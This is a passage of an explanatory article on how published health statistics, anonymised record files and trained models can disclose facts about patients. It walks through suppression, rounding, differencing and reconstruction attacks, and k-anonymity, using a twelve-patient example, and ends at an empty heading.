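# Re-identification from health statistics and membership inference against published AI models: which privacy protections carry over

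## What registers and trained models can reveal about a person

A health register systematically collects records on everyone in a defined group, such as all hospital patients or all cancer cases in a country. Denmark's National Patient Registry has covered hospital admissions nationwide since 1977, the country's register of causes of death goes back to 1970, and a personal identification number links each person's entries across these and other long-running Danish registers (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*). An outsider can assume that a cancer register contains nearly all cancer patients, because they are included without signing up, unlike the roughly 500,000 members of the UK Biobank research cohort, who chose to take part.

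The agencies that keep registers publish a great deal from them, mostly as tables and as files of records without names. These releases are subject to statistical disclosure control, the rules and methods that statistics offices and health agencies use to keep published results from revealing facts about individuals. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), the work of several European statistical offices, uses the term "disclosure" whenever someone learns something new about another person from released data. The classic worry is re-identification, which is linking released information to the person it came from. Researchers now also train predictive models on health records, and these models can leave the agency as well. They raise the worry of membership inference, which is deciding from a release whether a given person's data was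 used to produce it.

### A register of twelve patients

Suppose a small region with two districts, North and South, keeps a register of all twelve of its cancer patients.

| Patient | Birth year | Sex | District | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1946 | M | North | Lung cancer |
| 2 | 1949 | M | North | Lung cancer |
| 3 | 1951 | M | North | Lung cancer |
| 4 | 1948 | F | North | Lung cancer |
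| 5 | 1955 | F | North | Breast cancer |
| 6 | 1962 | F | North | Breast cancer |
| 7 | 1944 | M | South | Lung cancer |
| 8 | 1953 | M | South | Bowel cancer |
| 9 | 1958 | M | South | Bowel cancer |
| 10 | 1950 | F | South | Breast cancer |
| 11 | 1957 | F | South | Bowel cancer |
| 12 | 1991 | F | South | Leukaemia |

The agency's own copy also has names and health-service numbers. Zuo, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Data Anonymization for Pervasive Health Care*, call these direct identifiers because they explicitly point to a patient. Birth year, sex and district are quasi-identifiers, which don't name a person but can single one out in combination. Whether an attribute is a quasi-identifier depends on what outsiders know. A neighbour knows roughly how old someone is and where they live, but rarely knows their blood pressure. The diagnosis is the sensitive attribute, which an outsider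 might want to find out.

The agency can release three things from this register. One is a table of counts:

| | Lung | Breast | Bowel | Leukaemia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, North | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Women, North | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Men, South | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Women, South | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 |

Another option is a de-identified record file, which statisticians call microdata. *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines de-identification as any process that removes the association between identifying data and the person. Here it would mean publishing the twelve rows without names or health-service numbers, perhaps with birth years rounded to decades. The remaining option is a trained model, such as one that predicts the likely type of cancer from a person's birth year, sex and district.

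### What training does and what weights are

Training is a search for numbers that make a formula fit recorded data. The simplest case is a regression. Say the agency wants to express how common lung cancer is among its patients, using only sex and district:

share with lung cancer = a + b × (man) + c × (North) + d × (man and North)

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits the patient and 0 if it does not. A statistics program picks the values of a, b, c and d that bring the formula closest to the twelve records, here a = 0, b = 1/3, c = 1/3 and d = 1/3. The formula then gives 0 for women in South, 1/3 for men in South, 1/3 for women in North and 1 for men in North, which are the shares in the lung column of the table of counts. The four coefficients are summary statistics, but in this case they give the same information as that column.

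Most regressions don't expose the data so directly. When a regression includes age, smoking, income and a dozen other variables for many thousands of patients, each patient slightly influences every coefficient. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, explain that disclosure experts therefore class regression coefficients as "safe statistics", which an agency can release after minimal checks. The exception is a regression that reproduces a table of means, as the one above does. They expect this only where a regression has one or two yes-or-no variables, and a human checker can easily spot it.

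A neural network is a much longer formula. It passes the inputs through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has its own multiplier, called a weight. Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)*, also use "weights" for the multipliers in a logistic regression, which play the same mathematical role. The best weights for a large network can't be solved for directly, so the training program approaches them in small steps. It starts from random weights, computes predictions for a batch of records and measures how far they are from the recorded values. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next batch.

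Delphi-2M, a model built by Shmatko and colleagues, uses a person's past diagnoses to predict which of more than 1,000 diseases will come next, and when. They trained it on 402,799 UK Biobank participants, in 200,000 steps of 128 examples each. If one example is one person's history, training went over each participant's history about 64 times. The model has 2.2 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards but comes to between five and six for every person in the training data. For comparison, the Danish register records on which the team later tested the model contained about six diagnoses per person.

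A formula with that many adjustable numbers can store details of individual people. Memorisation is a model's retention of details from particular training records, as opposed to patterns that hold for people in general. A network with a few thousand weights, trained long enough on the twelve patients, could reproduce the whole register. Given a woman born in 1991 in South, it would predict leukaemia with near certainty, and the only basis for that prediction would be patient 12's record.

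Having room to memorise training data does not prove that a model did so. With its weights unchanged, Delphi-2M had an average AUC of 0.67 on the Danish registers, against 0.69 on later records from the Biobank. (The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a person who goes on to develop a disease above one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing.) A model that had mostly memorised British volunteers' records would not predict disease in Danes nearly as well. The team also found that the life histories the model generates resemble the training data no more closely than the histories of people held out of training do. This is reassuring about what the model produces in ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence about what a determined person could extract from the weights.

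Some kinds of model contain training records by design, even without memorisation in this sense. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts by looking up the most similar past cases, so it has to store the cases it was trained on. For the twelve patients, the model file would be the register without the names. Support vector machines, another common method, keep some of their training records for a similar reason. Ritchie and colleagues warn that researchers often do not know this when they ask to take such a model out of a secure environment, and that the staff who check outputs cannot always tell data from parameters.

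### Identity, attribute and membership disclosure

Hundepool and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disclosure. Identity disclosure happens when someone connects a released record with the person it describes. Suppose patient 12 is called Vera, and her neighbour knows her age, where she lives and that she is being treated for cancer. Only one row in the file fits, so the neighbour learns that she has leukaemia. South may well have a hundred women born in 1991, so a neighbour who didn't know that Vera was ill could not tell which of them the row describes.

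Attribute disclosure means learning a new fact about a person from a release, with or without finding their record. A colleague of patient 2, Karl, knows that he lives in North and is in the register, but not his birth year. Three rows fit, and all three list lung cancer, so the colleague learns his diagnosis without knowing which row is his. The table of counts also reveals it, as do the regression's four coefficients, which add up to 1 for a man from North. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), most of them at the US Census Bureau, describe a similar case in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, where a dataset implies that all ten people of a certain age, sex and ethnicity in one zip code have cancer. They consider this a breach of confidentiality for all ten, although nobody has identified any individual record.

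Membership disclosure came into the discussion with machine learning. The outsider learns only that a person's data was in the set behind the release. Josep Domingo-Ferrer, a co-author of the handbook, considers it weaker than the other two, but in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) he points out that it becomes serious when everyone in the training data has a certain disease. Anyone who discovers that a person was in the data then knows that the person has the disease, even if the data has no column for it. The twelve-patient register is such a case. An employer who could establish that a job applicant's record had gone into the cancer model would know that the applicant has had cancer.

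Domingo-Ferrer doubts that this happens much in practice, and part of his argument depends on how much of the population the training data covers. If the data is only a sample, a person can deny having been in it, since the matching record may belong to someone else with the same quasi-identifiers. If it covers the whole population, everybody is in it and there is nothing to discover. The second point is right for a census but not for a disease register. A cancer register covers everyone with cancer, and whether a given person is one of them is the secret. A complete register also reveals something about people outside it, because anyone who can rule out a match learns that the person has no registered cancer.

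The argument that a person can deny a match is stronger. Many people share the same birth year, sex and district, so a match on these three alone is weak evidence that a record belongs to a particular person. The argument weakens as records become more detailed, because hardly any two people share the same dated list of eight diagnoses.

### Facts about people in general and facts about a member

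A release can also change what outsiders believe about people whose records were never in it. The standard example, from *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011), is a smoker called Mary whose insurance premiums go up after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. They go up whether or not she took part in the study, so the harm comes from the finding, not from her participation. The finding may also help her if it gets her to stop smoking.

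This distinction has mattered in practice. In 2021 Kenny and colleagues used census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with newly protected census data as with the older version, and the team concluded that the new protection might not protect everyone's privacy. Ten privacy researchers replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that the team had confused a statistical relationship with information about individuals. Such a prediction depends on the voter's neighbourhood and surname, so it changes when the voter moves house. If it violated privacy, they wrote, science itself would be a privacy attack.

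An unwanted inference about a person usually counts as a privacy breach only if it happens because that person's own information was in the data. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper on the 2020 US census, uses this criterion. Applying it means comparing the actual release with the one the agency would have made without that person's information.

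Without Vera, the register would have no leukaemia column, so whatever the table reveals about leukaemia comes from her. Karl's case is less obvious. Without him, the row for men in North would show lung cancer in two out of two patients, and an outsider might still guess that a third man from North has it, though two patients are weak evidence. With Karl in the data, the outsider doesn't have to guess. In a national study of smoking, removing any one participant would leave the link between smoking and lung cancer the same to several decimal places. The table or model behind that finding therefore discloses nothing specific about a smoker who was left out of the data, and next to nothing about one who was in it.

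Not everyone thinks this settles the matter. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) describes a classifier that predicts private information about people who contributed no data to it, and argues that someone who believes they know a person's secret does not care where the knowledge came from. This seems right about the harm, but it offers the agency no practical guidance. Shokri and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, note that the maker of a model that generalises cannot prevent such inferences, because the correlations hold for the whole population regardless of whose records went into training. An agency can decline to publish a finding because of what people would do with it, but Jarmin and colleagues regard that as a policy decision, separate from confidentiality.

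The same comparison works for a model. If we retrain the network without Vera's record and it no longer returns leukaemia for a woman born in 1991 in South, the first answer came from her record and not from any pattern in cancer. Anyone can follow this comparison in a table by reading the cells, but nobody can follow it by reading 2.2 million weights, and the protections that agencies use on tables and records were not designed for weights. A minimum count protects a table cell because someone can count the patients behind it, and k-anonymity protects a record because other rows share its quasi-identifiers. Regression coefficients count as safe because there are few of them and each one mixes many patients. Each of these guarantees carries over to a published model only if the reason it holds also applies to the model's weights.

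## How disclosure rules protect published tables

An agency that publishes counts knows how many patients each one covers, and most disclosure rules start from that number. The basic rule is a threshold, the smallest count the agency will publish. A count of one describes a single patient, and with a count of two, either patient can subtract themselves and learn about the other. With three, no patient can do this alone. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023), a British manual for staff who review research results, therefore calls three the only threshold with a clear statistical justification. Most organisations use five or ten, to leave a margin of error and because higher counts make it harder to isolate a person by comparing tables.

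### Hiding small counts

The US Medicare agency does not let researchers publish any count from 1 to 10. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024), guidance from the centre that helps researchers use Medicare data, gives the example of 2,690 patients who had a certain procedure. By age group, they number 1,900, 400, 290, 94 and 6. Hiding the 6 is called primary suppression, but a reader could still work it out by subtracting the other four numbers from the total. The researcher therefore also has to hide a second number, such as the 94, which is called secondary suppression. A reader can then work out only that the two oldest groups have 100 patients in total. Merging them into one group of 100 would give the same information in a simpler table.

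The policy also covers small numbers that a reader could derive. If one table lists 200 white patients with diabetes and another reports that 4% of them have a stage III tumour, a reader can calculate that there are eight. Choosing which extra cells to hide is hard in a large table with row and column totals, so statistical offices use software such as the τ-ARGUS package, described in SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the European handbook.

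### The English hospital rule in full

NHS Digital, which ran England's hospital statistics and has since merged into NHS England, used to hide counts from 1 to 5. Its staff then checked every output by hand for cells that needed secondary suppression, which was slow and risked mistakes. Since September 2018 its analysts have used a rule that a computer can apply unaided, set out in NHS Digital's *Disclosure control methodology for Hospital Episode Statistics (HES)*. National counts need no protection for small numbers, though restrictions on certain diagnoses and procedures still apply. For any breakdown below national level, the steps are:

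1. If the national total is between 1 and 7, publish no breakdown.
2. Otherwise, replace every local count from 1 to 7 with an asterisk.
3. Leave zeros as they are.
4. Round every other count to the nearest 5.

Analysts replace counts from 1 to 7 with an asterisk and round larger counts to the nearest 5, so 8 and 12 become 10, and 13 becomes 15. They add up totals from the true counts before rounding, so the published figures in a row may not sum to its total. They calculate percentages from the rounded counts, and give none where either count is between 1 and 7. Exact percentages could reveal small counts. In a small clinic, for example, 63.64% almost certainly means 7 out of 11. NHS Digital had already met this problem in its sexual health statistics. According to its *Changes to the sexual and reproductive health activity dataset disclosure control methodology*, staff rounded every count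 to the nearest 5 and every percentage to a whole number, but still had to hide some figures by hand because readers could work out counts of 1 or 2.

OpenSAFELY, a platform on which researchers analyse English patient records, raised its threshold for hiding small counts from 5 to 7 because of rounding. *Applying statistical disclosure control*, the platform's guidance, explains that if analysts hide counts up to 5 and round the rest to the nearest 5, a published 5 can only stand for 6 or 7. With a threshold of 7, the lowest published figure is 10, which stands for anything from 8 to 12.

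Rounding is also meant to replace secondary suppression. If a row has 5 men and 12 women, 17 patients in all, NHS Digital would publish an asterisk for the men, 10 for the women and 15 for the total. The 10 means 8 to 12 women and the 15 means 13 to 17 patients, so the number of men could still be anything from 1 to 7, the range the asterisk already indicated. The government note *Data quality and disclosure control for hospital-based tooth extraction data* concludes that secondary suppression is no longer necessary under this rule.

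Rounding nearly always prevents readers from using a total to work out a suppressed count, but there are exceptions. Suppose a row has three age groups with 8, 8 and 1 patients, for a total of 17. Rounded to the nearest 5, with the smallest count suppressed, the published row is 10, 10, an asterisk and a total of 15. Each 10 stands for at least 8 patients, which makes at least 16, and a total of 15 stands for at most 17. The hidden count must therefore be exactly 1. This takes an unlucky combination of counts, but a computer could search thousands of tables for it. OpenSAFELY avoids the problem by having researchers calculate totals from the rounded counts. The total here would be 20, which reveals nothing about the hidden count.

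### Zeros and groups that share one value

Suppose the region with twelve cancer patients is one of many in a country where each of these cancers is common. Under the English rule, its table of counts would look like this:

| | Lung | Breast | Bowel | Leukaemia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, North | * | 0 | 0 | 0 | * |
| Women, North | * | * | 0 | 0 | * |
| Men, South | * | 0 | * | 0 | * |
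| Women, South | 0 | * | * | * | * |
| Total | * | * | * | * | 10 |

Only one nonzero number is left, and it is rounded. Karl's colleague still learns that Karl has lung cancer, because the other three cells in the row for men in North are zero. Ritchie uses the term "class disclosure" for this kind of attribute disclosure, in which everyone in a group has the same characteristic. If all 300 men in a district had lung cancer, no threshold would hide it, because class disclosure does not depend on the size of the group.

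Some zeros reveal nothing, such as the number of women with prostate cancer or, in Ritchie's example, the number of patients over 80 with a living parent. Statisticians call these structural zeros. Telling them apart from revealing zeros requires knowledge of the subject, so it is hard to automate. OpenSAFELY generally allows zeros but warns researchers about results that hold for nobody or for everybody in a group, and notes that these are often the most valuable ones for policy. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, the rules of a British secure environment for long-running population studies, has barred the release of any count below 10, including zero, since at least January 2026. Applied to the register, that rule would protect Karl but make the table useless, because only the grand total would remain.

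### Sums, averages and regressions

Some tables contain amounts, such as spending on medicines, instead of counts. A total over many patients can still reveal roughly how much was spent on one of them if that patient accounts for nearly all of it. A dominance rule catches such cases. Under the (n, k) version, a cell is unsafe if its n largest contributions make up more than k per cent of the total. If one patient's gene therapy costs 95,000 euros out of a district's 100,000, the cell fails the (1, 90) rule.

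SDCTools shows with a different example that the (1, 90) rule is too weak. Suppose a total of 100,000 includes contributions of 50,000 and 49,000. The cell passes because the largest contribution is only half the total. But the second-largest contributor can subtract its own 49,000 from the total and learn that the largest is at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high. In health data, this contributor would more likely be a hospital than a patient. The p% rule addresses this by subtracting the two largest contributions from the total and classing the cell as unsafe if the remainder is less than p per cent of the largest. With p = 10, the cell fails because the remainder is 1,000, below the required 5,000.

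Agencies keep the value of p secret because a contributor that knew it could put a tighter limit on another's contribution. Suppose a cell's total is 100,000 and the second-largest contributor gave 30,000. That contributor knows that the largest gave at most 70,000. If it also knew that the cell had passed a 10% rule, it could divide 70,000 by 1.1 and lower the limit to about 63,600.

For regressions, agencies check the residual degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. If there are as many coefficients as patients, the regression can fit every patient exactly, and someone who knows the patients' other characteristics can calculate each person's outcome. Ritchie gives 10 as the usual minimum. The regression on the twelve patients has four coefficients, so it has 8 residual degrees of freedom and fails. With 1,000 patients it would have 996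 and pass, but it would still reproduce the table. Checkers therefore also look for saturated regressions, which have a coefficient for every combination of their variables. NHS Digital's rule exempts all regressions, which is reasonable for large ones but would let the twelve-patient one through.

### Subtracting one table from another

All these rules apply to one table at a time, but readers can combine tables. Suppose the agency reports that 5 of its patients have lung cancer and 7 have other cancers. Later it answers a question about patients born in 1945 or later, of whom 4 have lung cancer and 7 have other cancers. Every number is above a threshold of three, but subtracting the second set of counts from the first shows that only one patient was born before 1945 and that this patient has lung cancer.

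| | Lung | Other | Total | Lung, rounded | Other, rounded | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 5 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Born 1945 or later | 4 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting one release from the other, which is called differencing, shows that exactly one patient was born before 1945 and that this patient has lung cancer. He is patient 7, born in 1944, whom we can call Otto. A neighbour who knows that Otto is having cancer treatment now knows which cancer he has. If the agency rounds the counts to the nearest 5, the two releases look the same and subtracting them reveals nothing.

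Rounding fails to protect a person whose inclusion moves a count across a rounding boundary. In a larger region with 13 lung cancer patients including Otto, the agency would round the total to 15 and the 12 patients born in 1945 or later to 10. A neighbour who knows that Otto is the only patient in the table born before 1945 can conclude from the difference that he has lung cancer. When counts are rounded to the nearest five, adding one patient moves a count across a boundary one time in five.

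Rounding the counts also does not protect averages. In an example from Ritchie, mean earnings in a village of 16 people are £49,125, and a researcher who leaves out the highest earner gets a mean of £32,400 for the other 15. Sixteen times the first mean minus fifteen times the second gives the missing person's earnings, £300,000. NHS Digital's rule would allow both averages, since each covers more than seven people.

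An agency can compare a new table with its earlier ones, but the number of possible comparisons grows quickly as it publishes more. One reason OpenSAFELY gives for rounding is that its platform has many active projects, so a researcher's results could be combined with other people's.

### From a few subtractions to a whole register

Differencing uses two tables to find one patient. With more tables, a reader can treat every published number as an equation and solve for the records themselves. Let w, x, y and z be the numbers of lung cancer patients among men in North, women in North, men in South and women in South. The agency publishes only three lung cancer counts, for the whole region, for men and for North:

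w + x + y + z = 5
w + y = 4
w + x = 4

Subtracting the men from the total gives x + z = 1, and subtracting North gives y + z = 1, so z is either 0 or 1. If z were 1, then x and y would be 0 and w would be 4, which is impossible because the agency has also reported that North has only three male patients. So z = 0, x = 1, y = 1 and w = 3. The reader can work out the whole lung column, including the two cells with one patient each and Karl's diagnosis, using only counts of three or more.

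Dinur and Nissim proved in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003) that such attacks work in general, even if the agency makes its answers slightly inaccurate. They model a database as a list of n people, each with a secret value, such as 1 for having lung cancer and 0 for not having it. An outsider can name any group of people and ask how many have a 1, and every answer is off by at most E.

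Suppose the outsider asks about every possible group, writes down every possible list of 0s and 1s, and crosses out each list that disagrees with any answer by more than E. The true list remains. In the group of people whose true value is 0, the true count is 0, so the agency's answer was at most E. Any remaining list therefore has at most 2E ones in that group, which means it is wrong about at most 2E of those people. The same argument applies to the people whose true value is 1, so any remaining list is wrong about at most 4E people in total.

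Under the English rule, the error E is at most 3, because rounding changes a count by no more than 2 and a reader who takes every asterisk to mean 4 is off by no more than 3. If the agency answered every question, an outsider could get the right value for all but at most 12 people, whether the region had a hundred patients or a million.

No agency answers every question, since even 30 patients form more than a billion possible groups. But Dinur and Nissim's main result is that a computer can reconstruct nearly all the values from far fewer random questions, provided the errors are well below the square root of the number of patients. For 10,000 patients the square root is 100, and an error of 2 or 3 is far below that. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a textbook by Dwork and Roth for the general lesson that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy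 privacy".

Published tables are less convenient for an attacker than this model, because an agency chooses the groups and patients with the same published characteristics always appear together. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale showed in ACM Queue in 2018 that ordinary tables can still be enough to reconstruct individual records. They invented a block of seven residents and a table of counts, mean ages and median ages, in which the agency had hidden every statistic based on one or two people and added secondary suppression. One line gives three men with a median age of 30 and a mean of 44. Their ages must add up to 132, and the middle one is 30, so the other two add up to 102. That leaves only 30 possible combinations of ages out of 317,750. Using the rest of the table as well, free software took about two seconds on a 2013 laptop to find the only set of seven people that fits. Hiding two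 more lines left eight possible solutions, but four of the residents were the same in all eight.

### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau tested whether individual records could be reconstructed from its own published tables. For the 2010 census it released more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single blocks, which can have just one resident. Its main protection was swapping, which exchanges some households' records between places before the tables are made. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, used 34 sets of tables to rebuild a record for each of 308.7 million people, with their block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The tables contain about five billion independent statistics on inhabited areas, or 16 per person.

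The rebuilt records agreed with the confidential census answers 91.9% of the time when ages were compared in groups of up to five years for most adults, as in the block tables. When exact ages were compared, 46.6% agreed. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the tables, and an attacker can establish this without seeing any confidential data. However, the attacker can be certain only of the swapped file, not of people's answers. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the swapped file agreed with the answers for only 74% of people.

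Critics objected that much of this was luck. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, simulated an attacker who guesses age and sex at random instead of using the tables. The guesses matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right for 77.8% of people. Combining the two methods gives a match rate of about 41%, close to the 46.48% that the Bureau had reported at the time. They added that census answers on age, sex and race are not very sensitive, and that no attacker would go to this much trouble to get them.

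Abowd and colleagues replied that the simulation inflated the match rate by letting several guesses match the same resident, but they confirmed the main point about national averages. When they linked the rebuilt records to names and addresses from commercial data vendors, race and ethnicity were correct in 41.2% of matches. Guessing the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity was correct in 45.9%.

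Their main reply is that the average mixes two kinds of people, as one block in Alabama shows. It had 16 residents, 12 Black and 4 white, and the tables allow only one reconstruction. An attacker who guesses that everyone is Black is right about 12 of the 16. But the tables show that the only man aged 67 to 69 is white, so someone who knows his address and age can learn his race. Without his own record, the tables would contain no man of that age. Under the criterion that a breach has to come from the person's own data, looking up his race is a breach, but guessing that his neighbours are Black is not.

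The team therefore looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, who lived in blocks with only one possible reconstruction, and who were the only resident of their sex and age group. Among those they could match to the commercial data, the rebuilt records gave the correct race and ethnicity for 95.4%. Guessing the most common combination was correct for 3.3%, and guessing in proportion to the block's make-up for 20.9%. With perfect information on names, addresses and ages, the attack was correct for about 2.3 million such people. That is less than 1% of the population, so the critics are right that for most people the tables add little to a good guess. But a health register consists largely of people for whom guessing fails, such as Vera, for whom "no leukaemia" is wrong although it is right for almost every woman in South.

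Another critic, Francis, argued in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) that an attacker can infer race and ethnicity even better from data with the Bureau's new protection for 2020, which adds random noise with a formal guarantee. This doesn't refute the Bureau, because such inferences can come from the make-up of the neighbourhood. When the team applied the new protection to the 2010 data, the attack's success with commercial data on people who differ from their neighbours fell from 95.4% to 21.7%, about the same as proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households only brought it down to 76.4%. Ruggles and Van Riper considered the loss of accuracy too great, since the noise affects every statistic below state level and makes the data less useful for research. Abowd and colleagues found the new tables accurate enough for redrawing voting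 districts, but they tested mainly for that use, so their results don't show whether the tables are good enough for health researchers who need reliable counts for small places.

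## How k-anonymity protects published records, and where it fails

Researchers often need records instead of tables to test relationships that no published table covers. A file of records has no small counts to hide, but an agency can still require each person in it to look the same as several others. Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed this rule, called k-anonymity, in 1998.

*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) defines k-anonymity with respect to a set of quasi-identifiers, Q. A record's effective anonymity is the number of records in the file, including itself, that have the same values on Q. The file is k-anonymous if every record's effective anonymity is at least k, where k is 2 or more.

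### Making the register 3-anonymous

No two of the twelve cancer patients have the same birth year, so at first every record has an effective anonymity of 1. The agency can raise this by generalising values (replacing them with broader ones) and suppressing them (blanking them out). In this example, the agency allows three levels of detail for birth year: the exact year, a thirty-year band (1940–1969 or 1970–1999) or an asterisk.

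The bands are enough for three of the four combinations of sex and district. They fail for the women in South, because Vera was born in 1991 and the other two in the 1950s. Deleting Vera's row would not help, since it would leave a group of two. The agency therefore blanks out the birth year of all three women. Each line here stands for three records:

| Birth year | Sex | District | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
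| 1940–1969 | M | North | Lung, lung, lung |
| 1940–1969 | F | North | Lung, breast, breast |
| 1940–1969 | M | South | Lung, bowel, bowel |
| * | F | South | Breast, bowel, leukaemia |

Vera's neighbour, who knows her age, sex and district and that she has cancer, now finds three rows that could be Vera's and has a one in three chance of picking the right one. In general, someone who knows only the attributes in Q cannot narrow a person down to fewer than k records, so the chance of picking the right record is at most 1/k.

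Agencies choose k according to who will get the data. In *De-identifying a public use microdata file* (2011), El Emam, Paton and colleagues note that k = 5 is common for data that goes to researchers under an agreement, and that some agencies accept 3 under strict conditions. They chose k = 20 for a file of Canadian hospital stays that anyone could download.

### Groups that share a diagnosis

K-anonymity limits only how well someone can find a person's record. Karl's colleague still learns that he has lung cancer, since all three men in North have it.

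The usual fix is l-diversity, which in its simplest form requires at least l different values of the sensitive attribute in every group. To reach l = 2, the agency could drop sex from the records in North. Karl would then be in a group of six, four with lung cancer and two with breast cancer. This satisfies the rule but hardly protects him, because breast cancer is rare in men and his colleague knows that. Dropping the district from the men's records works better because it puts him in a group of four men with lung cancer and two with bowel cancer.

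A diverse group can still differ greatly from the rest of the file. Suppose 1% of the patients in a file have HIV, but half of those in one group do. The group contains both values, yet anyone who can place a person in it can raise their estimate of the chance that the person has HIV from 1% to 50%. A stricter rule, t-closeness, limits this by requiring the mix of diagnoses in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole file. One simple way to measure the distance is to add up the excess for every diagnosis that is more common in the group than in the file. Among the six men, 67% have lung cancer, against 42% of all patients, and 33% have bowel cancer, against 25%. The distance is 25 plus 8 percentage points, or about 0.33.

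If the agency required t = 0.2, it could not separate men from women, and the file would no longer show that breast cancer mainly affects women. A small t protects patients by weakening the link between their characteristics and their diseases, but researchers often want to study that link.

### Two releases that intersect

Suppose the agency publishes the version that groups the men together, and later publishes a second file for a study of age. The second file leaves out the district and splits the women into two groups by year of birth. The women born in 1955 or earlier have one lung cancer and two breast cancers, and those born later have one breast cancer, one bowel cancer and one leukaemia. The men again form one group. Both files are 3-anonymous and have at least two diagnoses in every group.

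Patient 10, whom we can call Ingrid, was born in 1950 and lives in South. The first file narrows her diagnosis to breast cancer, bowel cancer or leukaemia, and the second narrows it to lung or breast cancer. Only breast cancer is in both, so someone who knows her birth year and district, and that she is in the register, can work out her diagnosis.

A similar failure happened with real data when Harvard and MIT published records of 476,532 students on their online learning platform, EdX. Experts made the file 5-anonymous on 17 sets of attributes separately, such as a student's demographics together with the number of forum posts in one course. Cohen combined the sets and found that 7.1% of students were unique. Many students had left out their age or sex, which makes a match less certain, but 1.9% were unique even allowing for that. The file was also not 5-anonymous on the list of courses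 taken, because the experts had deleted some rows after checking it. Cohen then searched LinkedIn for 135 of the students and, with an estimated confidence of 90 to 95%, identified three, all of whom had failed to complete a course.

One fix, m-invariance, keeps the set of diagnoses in a person's group the same from one release to the next, which would have protected Ingrid. El Emam and colleagues used a simpler method for the two public files they designed, drawing each from a different 10% of hospital stays so that no record was in both. Both methods work only if the same agency controls all the releases.

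### Reversing the generalisation

An agency normally generalises data no more than it has to, because generalising makes the data less useful. Cohen showed that this practice itself reveals information. In the published file, the women in South have an asterisk where everyone else has the birth-year band 1940–1969. If all three women had been born in the same band, the agency would have printed it. A reader can conclude that at least one was born between 1940 and 1969 and at least one later. Since most cancer patients are old, the more likely split is two older women and one younger one, which is the actual split.

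Cohen calls recovering detail in this way downcoding. In the general attack, the attacker looks for groups of k records in which one person is unusual. In each column, the agency prints a narrow range if all k values fit into it and a wide range if one does not. The wide ranges show the columns in which the unusual person differs from the rest.

Cohen proved that, for some kinds of data, this attack works against every method that generalises values along fixed levels and no further than necessary. In one theorem, the attacker recovers detail in at least three-eighths of the attributes for a constant share of the records. In the other, which needs more contrived data, the attacker recovers detail in every attribute of every record, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

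The attack works even if the agency treats every attribute, including the diagnosis, as a quasi-identifier. In that case l-diversity and t-closeness add nothing to k-anonymity, so they fail too. Cohen suggests switching to differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a release and does not rely on quasi-identifiers. The threat to actual hospital files is less clear, because the theorems need many attributes and data with a particular structure. Cohen also did not test the attack on real anonymisation software, and none of the common packages appears to guarantee minimal generalisation.

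### Guessing what an attacker knows

A more practical weakness is that someone has to decide which attributes belong in Q. Mawji, Longstaff and colleagues (2022), in *A proposed de-identification framework for a cohort of children*, did this for 1,750 children treated at a Ugandan hospital. For each of 241 variables, they asked whether it stays the same over time, whether it differs enough between children to tell them apart, and whether an acquaintance could know it. Wheezing did not count because it is temporary, common and unlikely to be known to an acquaintance. Two investigators classified the variables independently, disagreed on 22, and then settled on 53 quasi-identifiers. In reaching k = 15, the team dropped 45 of these, about half of them because too few children had a recorded value.

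El Emam and colleagues had to make a similar guess for 2.4 million Canadian hospital stays. They assumed the attacker was a neighbour who knew a patient's age group, sex and province, and roughly why the patient was in hospital, but not the exact diagnosis code or whether the patient was in the 10% sample. Even so, reaching k = 20 meant suppressing about a fifth of the diagnoses. In one of the files, the diagnosis group was missing for 17% of patients in the western provinces and 53% in the northern territories. In the other, it was missing for every patient who had stayed between 64 and 84 days. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the files would suit teaching and preparing analyses, but that complex research needed a more detailed file under a data-sharing agreement.

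### Patients found in published records

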